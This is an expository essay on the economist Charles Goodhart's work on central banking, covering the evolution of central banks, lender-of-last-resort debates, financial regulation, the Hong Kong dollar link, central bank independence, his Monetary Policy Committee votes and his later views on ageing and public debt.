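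In Britain before 1914, the Bank of England was supposed to respond to a loss of gold by reducing the domestic money supply. Goodhart found that the money supply hardly responded. When business picked up, the commercial banks lent more and the Bank supplied the extra reserves they needed.

*The Evolution of Central Banks*, which LSE published in 1985 and MIT Press in a longer version in 1988, is his general account of how this relationship developed. Paniagua (2016), in *The institutional rationale of central banking reconsidered*, sets out its steps:

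1. Banks find it convenient to keep some of their reserves with a large, well-established bank, so reserves gradually collect in one or two places.
2. The bank that holds them becomes the place the others turn to when they run short of cash.
3. It also competes with those banks for business, so in a crisis it may profit from letting a rival fail.
4. To do the job properly, it has to stop competing and stop trying to maximise profit.
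5. Because it supports the other banks, it has to supervise them and limit the risks they take.

*The Evolution of Central Banks* (Goodhart, 1988) treats supervising and supporting banks as the core of central banking, with control of the money supply coming later. Goodhart wrote that the monetary functions were "largely grafted onto the supervisory functions". The book covers the Bank of England, the Bank of Japan, the Federal Reserve and eight European central banks. According to the publisher's summary, Goodhart considered it crucial to a central bank's role that it does not compete.

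Free-banking economists think private banks that issue their own notes and regulate one another would be stable without a central bank. Selgin (1993), in *The Rationalization of Central Banks*, welcomed Goodhart's book as a rare attempt to say what was wrong with free banking, but argued that it underestimated the effect of the law. For more than a century before 1826, for example, the Bank of England was the only bank in England with more than six partners that could issue notes. Reserves may have collected there because Parliament had kept its rivals small. Selgin also thought Goodhart exaggerated how often free banking would produce crises.

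Paniagua adds that governments set up the early central banks mainly to raise money, often for war. The number of central banks rose from 19 in 1900 to 174 in 2000, in waves that followed international campaigns and decolonisation. These waves are hard to see as the natural result of banks pooling their reserves.

Goodhart (1994), in *The Free Banking Challenge to Central Banks*, replied that every historical episode of free banking had ended with a central bank. He considered three possible causes: flaws in the theory, governments' desire for the profits of issuing money, and crises. The historical record therefore leaves the argument open, because governments that wanted those profits would have ended free banking whether or not it worked. Goodhart agreed that several central banks began as a source of war finance. His theory is more convincing about why these banks later stopped competing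 with other banks and began to support them than about why they were founded.

Canada is an awkward case for Goodhart. Bordo and Schwartz point out that its banks operated as a club without a central bank until 1935, and Goodhart has written that Canada's banking system came through the Depression better than that of the United States, which had a central bank. He attributes this to Canada having a few large banks, while the United States had thousands of small ones. That explanation is plausible, but it implies that the structure of the banking system can matter more than whether there is a central bank.

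### The lender of last resort

In a panic, a lender of last resort lends to banks that cannot borrow elsewhere. The Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot gave the classic advice that the central bank should lend freely, at a high interest rate, to anyone with good collateral. Later writers usually add that the central bank should help banks that are illiquid (short of cash) but not those that are insolvent (owing more than their assets are worth).

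Goodhart called the distinction between illiquid and insolvent banks a myth. A bank that needs emergency help has loans that are hard to value, and the central bank has to decide quickly. He and Dirk Schoenmaker studied 104 bank crises from the 1980s and 1990s. The central bank carried out a rescue on its own in only two of them.

He also disagreed with monetarists about why panics do so much damage. Monetarists emphasise the fall in the money supply when people turn their deposits into cash. Goodhart pointed out that depositors can easily move their money from a weak bank to a strong one, but borrowers cannot move their loans. When a bank fails and calls in its loans, a sound small firm may have nowhere else to borrow, because no other bank knows it well enough.

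Bordo and Schwartz disagreed with much of this. They argued that:

- a central bank need not judge whether a bank is solvent if the bank can provide more than enough collateral
- American supervisors already grade banks, so the Federal Reserve can tell which ones are insolvent
- banks that gain deposits will be eager to lend to good borrowers, many of whom already have several lenders
- if an insolvent bank needs rescuing, the government should pay for it, not the central bank

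The last point is strong, since a rescue can cost taxpayers money and elected politicians should answer for it. The point about collateral is only partly right. Good collateral protects the central bank, but if the borrower turns out to be insolvent, the loan has given some creditors time to get their money out and left fewer good assets for the others. The confidence in supervisors' grades now looks misplaced, since economists still disagree about whether Lehman Brothers was solvent when it failed in 2008.

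### Regulation and default

For much of Goodhart's time at the Bank, nobody there worried much about financial stability. Goodhart explained in *The changing role of central banks* (2011) that strict post-war controls had kept the system safe but dull. Banks lent to their biggest and safest customers first and had little reason to innovate. When a group of small British banks got into trouble in 1973–74, the Bank had one fairly senior official and four or five juniors supervising the whole system.

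Supervision grew quickly after that, with very little input from economists. The Bank's supervisors found out what the better banks did and pressed the others to copy it. This can raise standards, but it does not protect against mistakes that the better banks are also making.

Supervisors from the leading economies began to meet as the Basel Committee in the same period. Goodhart's 2011 history of the committee covers 1974 to 1997. The committee had no legal power, but many countries adopted its 1988 agreement. The agreement required a bank's capital, the part of its funding that can absorb losses, to be at least 8% of its assets, weighted for risk.

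In his 2004 Per Jacobsson lecture, "Some New Directions for Financial Stability?", Goodhart discussed how central banks should analyse and prevent financial instability. He took the subject seriously before the crisis, though this does not mean he predicted it.

The Geneva Report of 2009, which he wrote with Markus Brunnermeier, Andrew Crockett, Avinash Persaud and Hyun Song Shin, argued that regulators had focused too much on individual banks. Suppose a bank has assets of £100 billion and capital of £5 billion, and must keep its capital at 5% of its assets. If it loses £1 billion, its remaining £4 billion of capital supports only £80 billion of assets, so it has to sell £19 billion. Selling is prudent for one bank, but if every bank sells at once, prices fall and they all lose more capital.

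The report therefore recommended that capital requirements rise in booms and fall in slumps. Basel III, the set of international rules that followed in 2010, included an extra requirement of this kind. Such a requirement is difficult to apply because regulators have to recognise a dangerous boom while it is happening and restrain it when almost everyone is enjoying it.

Goodhart's main claim in this work is that low inflation and apparently prudent banks do not guarantee a stable financial system. Bordo and Schwartz complained that he generally noticed the failures of markets more readily than those of regulators. This was less true by 2011, when he described the Depression as a "huge failure for central banks" and called nostalgia for the post-war controls misplaced. He has also worried that regulation makes banks too similar. Huw van Steenis (2026), in a column for the *Financial Times*,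 explains that if the rules push similar banks away from the same risks at the same time, a single shock can hit all of them. Van Steenis therefore recommends a more varied financial system rather than less regulation.

Goodhart worked with the economist Dimitri Tsomocos to bring default into economic theory. In many standard models everyone always repays, so any promise is as good as cash and banks have little to do. Van Steenis recalls Goodhart saying that default is as important to liquidity as sin is to religion. In his models with Tsomocos, borrowers decide how much of their debt to repay by weighing the gain from defaulting against a penalty. Banks differ from one another, so trouble at one can spread to the rest through the loans between them.

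These models can represent a banking crisis, which a model without default cannot. But they are complicated, and the penalty stands for things that are hard to measure, such as a damaged reputation or the loss of future credit. The researcher has to choose a value for the penalty, and the results can depend on that choice. Economists who defended rational expectations had made a similar complaint about the alternatives Goodhart preferred.

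## Central bank independence: Hong Kong, New Zealand and the Monetary Policy Committee

A central bank with operational independence chooses how to set interest rates to meet a goal that the government has set, usually a published target for inflation. A central bank with goal independence also chooses the goal. The European Central Bank (ECB), for example, has a treaty duty to keep prices stable but decides what rate of inflation counts as price stability.

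A currency board has almost no discretion. It promises to exchange the local currency for a foreign one at a fixed price and holds enough foreign currency to keep that promise. Local interest rates then depend on how much people choose to exchange.

Goodhart has worked with both currency boards and independent central banks. He thought a currency board was right for Hong Kong in 1983, but in most other cases he has argued that central banks should have operational independence.

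### The Hong Kong dollar link

In September 1983, talks between Deng Xiaoping and Margaret Thatcher about Hong Kong's future were going badly, and people began moving their money out. The Hong Kong dollar, which had floated freely since 1974, fell to about HK$9.60 to the US dollar, and local prices began to rise. Beijing accused the British of getting their money out early. Goodhart says this was untrue, and that Beijing's threats made the panic worse. Higher interest rates would have supported the currency, but property prices were already falling and the banks feared pushing them down further.

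The Chancellor, Nigel Lawson, sent two officials who knew some monetary economics, Goodhart and the Treasury's David Peretz, to Hong Kong. They found that the colony's monetary adviser had publicly promised a reform but had no clear plan for one. John Greenwood, an economist at the fund manager G.T. Management, had a plan to link the currency to the US dollar through a currency board. But he had fiercely criticised the floating system that the chief secretary had set up, and the officials in charge were too unsure of the subject to accept a scheme from an outspoken local critic. Goodhart and Peretz decided that Greenwood was right, then worked out the transition and the technical details with a lot of help from local bankers.

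Hong Kong linked its dollar to the US dollar on 17 October 1983, at HK$7.80 to US$1. The commercial banks that issue Hong Kong's banknotes pay US$1 into the government's Exchange Fund for every HK$7.80 of new notes, and get it back if they return the notes. If the market price of a US dollar rises to HK$8, a bank can return HK$7.80 in notes, receive US$1 and sell it for HK$8. This takes Hong Kong dollars out of circulation, which tends to raise local interest rates and bring the exchange rate back towards 7.80.

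The drawback is that Hong Kong gets interest rates set to suit the United States. In *The Objectives for, and Conduct of, Monetary Policy in the 1990s*, Goodhart (1992) noted that low American rates were feeding a boom in Hong Kong. He recommended fixing the exchange rate only for a major political or economic reason. Hong Kong had one, because it was a British colony about to pass to China, and its flexible markets could adapt to American interest rates.

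Even this system left some room for discretion. *The Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (Hartmann, Huang and Schoenmaker, 2018) describes the attack of 1998, when speculators bet against both the currency and Hong Kong shares. They expected to profit either way, because shares would fall if the authorities defended the link with high interest rates, and the currency would fall if they gave it up. The authorities responded by buying about 5% of the stock market, which no currency-board rule required, and the link survived.

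### New Zealand and the governor's pay

New Zealand's Labour government passed the Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act in 1989. Under the Act, the finance minister and the governor agree and publish an inflation target, and the Reserve Bank sets interest rates to meet it. The first agreement set the target at 0–2%.

As one of the outside advisers, Goodhart commented on the draft in writing and spoke in favour of it before a parliamentary committee. He credits the framework to people in Wellington and thinks that Don Brash, the governor, was far too generous about Goodhart's part in it. His theory of why a Labour government did this was that markets trust Labour governments less on inflation, so these governments gain more from giving up control of interest rates, and their conservative opponents can hardly object.

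Goodhart's main proposal was to tie the governor's salary to success in meeting the target. The government rejected this on the Treasury's advice, mainly because a governor who raised interest rates would seem to be increasing his own income while other people lost theirs. Goodhart conceded that this argument had some force, but ten years later he still called the decision a personal disappointment. Goodhart's law suggests another objection. The governor could not easily manipulate the price index, but a governor paid for meeting a single target would have a reason to neglect everything else, including the safety of the banks.

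### Why politicians should not set interest rates

Most academic supporters of independence relied on the time-inconsistency argument, which Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott published in 1977 and Robert Barro and David Gordon developed in 1983. Unexpected inflation raises employment for a while, because workers and firms agreed wages on the assumption that prices would be lower. A government that has promised low inflation is therefore tempted to break its promise once wages are settled. In a simple version, it tries to minimise:

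loss = ½π² − k(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expect, and k is the value the government puts on the jobs gained from one point of surprise inflation. Once πᵉ is fixed, the loss is smallest when π = k. But people can work this out, so they expect inflation of k and nobody is surprised. If k is 4, the country has 4% inflation and no extra jobs. It would be better off if the government could not break its promise.

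One remedy is to give control of interest rates to someone with a smaller k. Another is to fine the governor k for each point of inflation, which adds kπ to the loss and makes it smallest when inflation is zero. Goodhart recommended a contract of this kind in New Zealand some years before Carl Walsh showed, in 1995, that one could be optimal.

Goodhart never accepted the theory. In most of these models the authorities control prices instantly and perfectly, which he called "absolute nonsense". In reality, a change in interest rates affects spending over several quarters, and inflation later still, so a government could hardly time a surprise to suit an election. Goodhart saw little evidence that governments had tried. He and Haizhou Huang developed the point about lags in a 1998 paper. He had already made fun of the theory in a spoof report to the governor of the Bank of England, "Game Theory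 for Central Bankers".

Goodhart's own explanation was simpler. Because interest rates take time to affect inflation, the right time to raise them is before inflation has clearly gone up. But forecasts are uncertain and higher rates hurt people immediately, so politicians wait for undeniable proof, especially before elections. By then inflation is harder to stop. They act "too little, too late" without meaning to fool anyone, and pressure from the public and the press makes them wait as much as their own interests do.

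Both accounts predict higher inflation when politicians set monetary policy, so high inflation cannot show which is right. The remedy for dishonest promises is a governor with different preferences or a different contract, while the remedy for delay is a central bank that acts on forecasts. Goodhart's account describes monetary policy more realistically, but it also means that independence can solve only part of the problem. In 1992 he wrote that central bankers were cautious by nature too, and that they would have to justify their decisions to the public whatever their legal position.

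Goodhart considered a rule to counter this. The interest rate would be 3% at zero inflation and would normally rise by 1½ points for each point of inflation. Twice a year, the governor would have to explain any departure from the rule. The following year, John Taylor published a more famous rule with the same 1½-point response to inflation. Goodhart thought his own rule was probably too mechanical, and that governors would find it too easy to justify exceptions.

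The international evidence for independence is weaker than its supporters often suggest. Alberto Alesina and Larry Summers found lower inflation in countries with more independent central banks, in a well-known study. But Hendrickson (2026), in *Should Central Banks Be Independent?*, warns that the wider research is more nuanced and depends on how economists define independence. Voters' dislike of inflation may also explain both low inflation and the choice of an independent central bank. Goodhart described the early studies as delightful but "not notably conclusive".

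The main objection in principle to central bank independence is that unelected officials should not have so much power. Goodhart took this seriously, so he wanted the government to choose the target. He thought that letting the European system choose its own target left "an excessive democratic deficit". He was a member of the Roll Committee, which made the case for an independent Bank of England in 1993. *The Central Bank and the Financial System* (1995) collects his papers from this period on the role of central banks, European monetary union and financial regulation.

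### Voting on the Monetary Policy Committee

On 6 May 1997 the new Labour Chancellor, Gordon Brown, gave the Bank of England operational independence. A Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) would set interest rates by majority vote, and an Act of 1998 made this law. *The Dissent Voting Behaviour of Bank of England MPC Members* (Spencer, 2006) points out that the Chancellor kept considerable influence, since he could change the inflation target and had a say in appointments.

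Goodhart was one of the first external members, whom the Chancellor chose from outside the Bank. He served for three years, from the first meeting in June 1997 to May 2000. Harris and Spencer (2008), in *Decade of Dissent*, counted the votes of every member up to May 2007. These are the figures for Goodhart and some of the people he served with:

| Member | Votes | Dissents for lower rates | Dissents for higher rates |
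|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Goodhart | 36 | 0 | 3 |
| Willem Buiter | 36 | 8 | 9 |
| DeAnne Julius | 45 | 14 | 0 |
| Alan Budd | 18 | 0 | 4 |
| Mervyn King | 121 | 0 | 13 |
| Eddie George (governor) | 74 | 0 | 0 |

Goodhart dissented in about 8% of his votes, while external members as a group dissented in more than 20%, usually because they wanted lower rates.

Goodhart's three dissents came at consecutive meetings, from January to March 1998, and each time he wanted an immediate rise in interest rates from 7.25%. According to the Bank of England's *Minutes of the MPC Meeting held on 7 and 8 January 1998*, he, Buiter and Budd lost by five votes to three. King joined them in February and March, splitting the committee four–four, and the governor used his casting vote to keep rates unchanged. In April Goodhart rejoined the majority, which still favoured no change.

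The committee finally raised the rate to 7.5% in June. The next day *The Guardian* blamed the rise on Goodhart, who farmed sheep part-time, and Farmers Weekly's *Sheep farmer blamed for interest-rate rise vote* (1998) reported the claim that he had cast the deciding vote. The minutes, published in July, show that the vote was eight to one, so no single member's vote decided the outcome.

Goodhart did not always favour higher rates. He voted for a half-point cut to 5.5% in February 1999 and for a rise from 5.25% to 5.5% in November. In December he voted for no change when three colleagues wanted another rise.

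Over his term, the rate rose from 6.25% just before the first meeting to 7.5% in June 1998, fell to 5% a year later and was back up to 6% by the time he left. The inflation target was 2.5%, measured by retail prices excluding mortgage interest. Inflation on this measure averaged 2.8% in 1997, 2.6% in 1998, 2.3% in 1999 and 2.1% in 2000.

Goodhart's dissents fit his view that central banks should act early, and inflation did briefly pass 3% in the spring of 1998. But by the autumn the committee had started cutting rates because of a financial crisis abroad and slower growth at home. An earlier rise might have made little difference.

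### The MPC and the European system

In October 1999, in the middle of his term, Goodhart gave a lecture on what was unusual about the MPC and the new European System of Central Banks. Goodhart (1999) explained in *Recent Developments in Central Banking* that the MPC's members took personal responsibility for the inflation forecast, whereas in nearly all other central banks the staff were responsible for it. MPC work took about a week of a member's time in an ordinary month, but about three weeks in a month with a forecast, which had about ten extra meetings. Goodhart was the only external member who also had an academic job.

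He ranked the benefits of a published forecast that the members had to sign, starting with the most important:

1. The public can see why the committee acts, and markets can predict what it will do.
2. It is hard to publish a forecast that misses the target without changing interest rates.
3. The members learn how little anyone knows about the future.
4. The forecast itself may be better.
5. Outsiders can hold the committee to account.

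Goodhart put accountability last because outside forecasters could already tell whether a central bank was likely to miss its target. The ECB's decision not to publish its own forecast therefore did not make him suspect it of favouring inflation.

Goodhart worried that the euro had one central bank but eleven finance ministries. If a large bank failed, it was unclear who would pay for a rescue, so he wanted emergency lending to stay mainly with the national central banks. He thought the limits on government deficits were crude, because they gave a country with little debt no more freedom than one with a lot. A country in difficulty also could not count on the migration, wage changes and transfers of tax money that help a depressed region within a single state. History suggested that political union normally came before a shared currency, and he called trying the reverse a "brave policy",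 a phrase he borrowed from the television comedy *Yes Minister*.

The euro debt crisis that began in 2010 showed that he was right to worry about the euro area's lack of a finance ministry. But the euro area moved away from the national arrangements he preferred when the ECB began supervising the area's largest banks in 2014.

### Ageing, public debt and his later doubts

Van Steenis recalls that at a 2017 event for the twentieth anniversary of the Bank's independence, Goodhart joked that it had been a nice idea while it lasted. He doubted whether independence would survive but did not question that it was desirable.

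Goodhart and Manoj Pradhan, a former colleague at Morgan Stanley, set out the first part of the argument in *The Great Demographic Reversal* (2020). LSE Business Review's *How demography influences monetary policy* (2016) had summarised an earlier version. For about thirty years the world had an unusually large supply of workers. The baby boomers were of working age, more women took jobs, and China and eastern Europe joined the world trading system. This held down wages and the prices of goods. Now birth rates are low, the boomers are retiring, and the number of dependants per worker is rising. Retired people consume without producing, and scarce workers can demand higher pay. Goodhart and Pradhan therefore expected more inflation and higher interest rates, but less inequality.

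Japan is the obvious counterexample because it has combined an ageing population with low inflation, as *Charles Goodhart on inflation, central banking, and more* (2024) notes. Goodhart and Pradhan reply that Japan aged while labour was plentiful elsewhere. More of its older people stayed in work, and its companies could move production abroad, particularly to China, which the whole world cannot do. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the theory harder to test, because no country has yet aged in a world where labour is scarce everywhere. India and Africa also still have growing workforces, though Goodhart and Pradhan doubt that they can repeat what China did.

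Other economists expect ageing to lower interest rates, because people save more for a longer retirement and firms with fewer workers need less new equipment. In their second book, *The Unanchored Central Banker* (2026), Goodhart and Pradhan reply that government borrowing will more than offset any extra household saving, according to LSE's *Book Launch of The Unanchored Central Banker* (2026).

A more basic objection is that a shortage of workers should raise wages relative to prices, but need not cause lasting inflation if the central bank raises interest rates enough. The second book is largely about why it may not be able to. Roughly:

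yearly change in debt ratio = (r − g) × debt ratio + primary deficit

Goodhart told the Financial Times, in the 2026 interview *Charles Goodhart*, that central banks used to have the "anchor" of g being greater than r, and that it had gone. Here g is the growth rate of national income and r is the average interest rate on public debt. If debt equals a year's national income and the primary deficit (the government's deficit before interest payments) is zero, the ratio of debt to national income falls by about two percentage points a year when r is 2% and g is 4%, and rises by about two points when the rates are reversed.

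Ageing adds to the primary deficit through pensions, health and care. At a panel in September 2026, reported in Central Banking's *Demographics force central banks into balancing act*, Goodhart said that the burden comes from the years people spend in care, not from healthy old people. In 1999 he saw little difficulty in combining an independent central bank with government control of the budget, because a finance minister who wanted lower interest rates could borrow less. The new argument is that borrowing less has become very hard, so governments will press central banks to keep rates low, and central banks will have to buy government bonds more often to calm the market, as the Bank of England did after Liz Truss's budget in 2022.

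Goodhart said in the same interview that nobody knew whether artificial intelligence (AI) could lower inflation as much as China's entry into world trade had. He said past technologies had taken time to take effect, and for now spending on data centres and energy made AI inflationary. He thought progress against dementia would matter more for future public finances.

British inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, a 41-year high. The Bank raised its rate to 5.25% in 2023 and later cut it five times in a year, according to City AM's *Hawks vs Doves*. A postscript to the 2020 book had predicted that inflation would pass 5% in 2021 and might approach 10%, when few other economists expected this. The prediction rested mainly on government spending and money creation during the pandemic, not on ageing. The pandemic, the war in Ukraine and the growth of the money supply are more likely causes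 of the sharp rise and fall in inflation than ageing, which is too slow to explain them.

In another Financial Times interview, Sam Fleming's *Charles Goodhart* (2023), Goodhart accepted much of the central banks' defence that they had faced unforeseeable shocks, but said they had also failed to notice that labour was becoming scarcer. The episode gives some support to his older argument about delay, since the Bank did not start raising rates until December 2021, when inflation was already above 5%. It fits his newer argument less well, because central banks then raised rates steeply despite very large public debts.

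Goodhart told the Financial Times in 2026 that he did not think central banks had caused the long fall in inflation from the 1990s to 2020. He believes cheap labour was responsible. If so, the low inflation of those years is much weaker evidence for the central bank independence he had long recommended.
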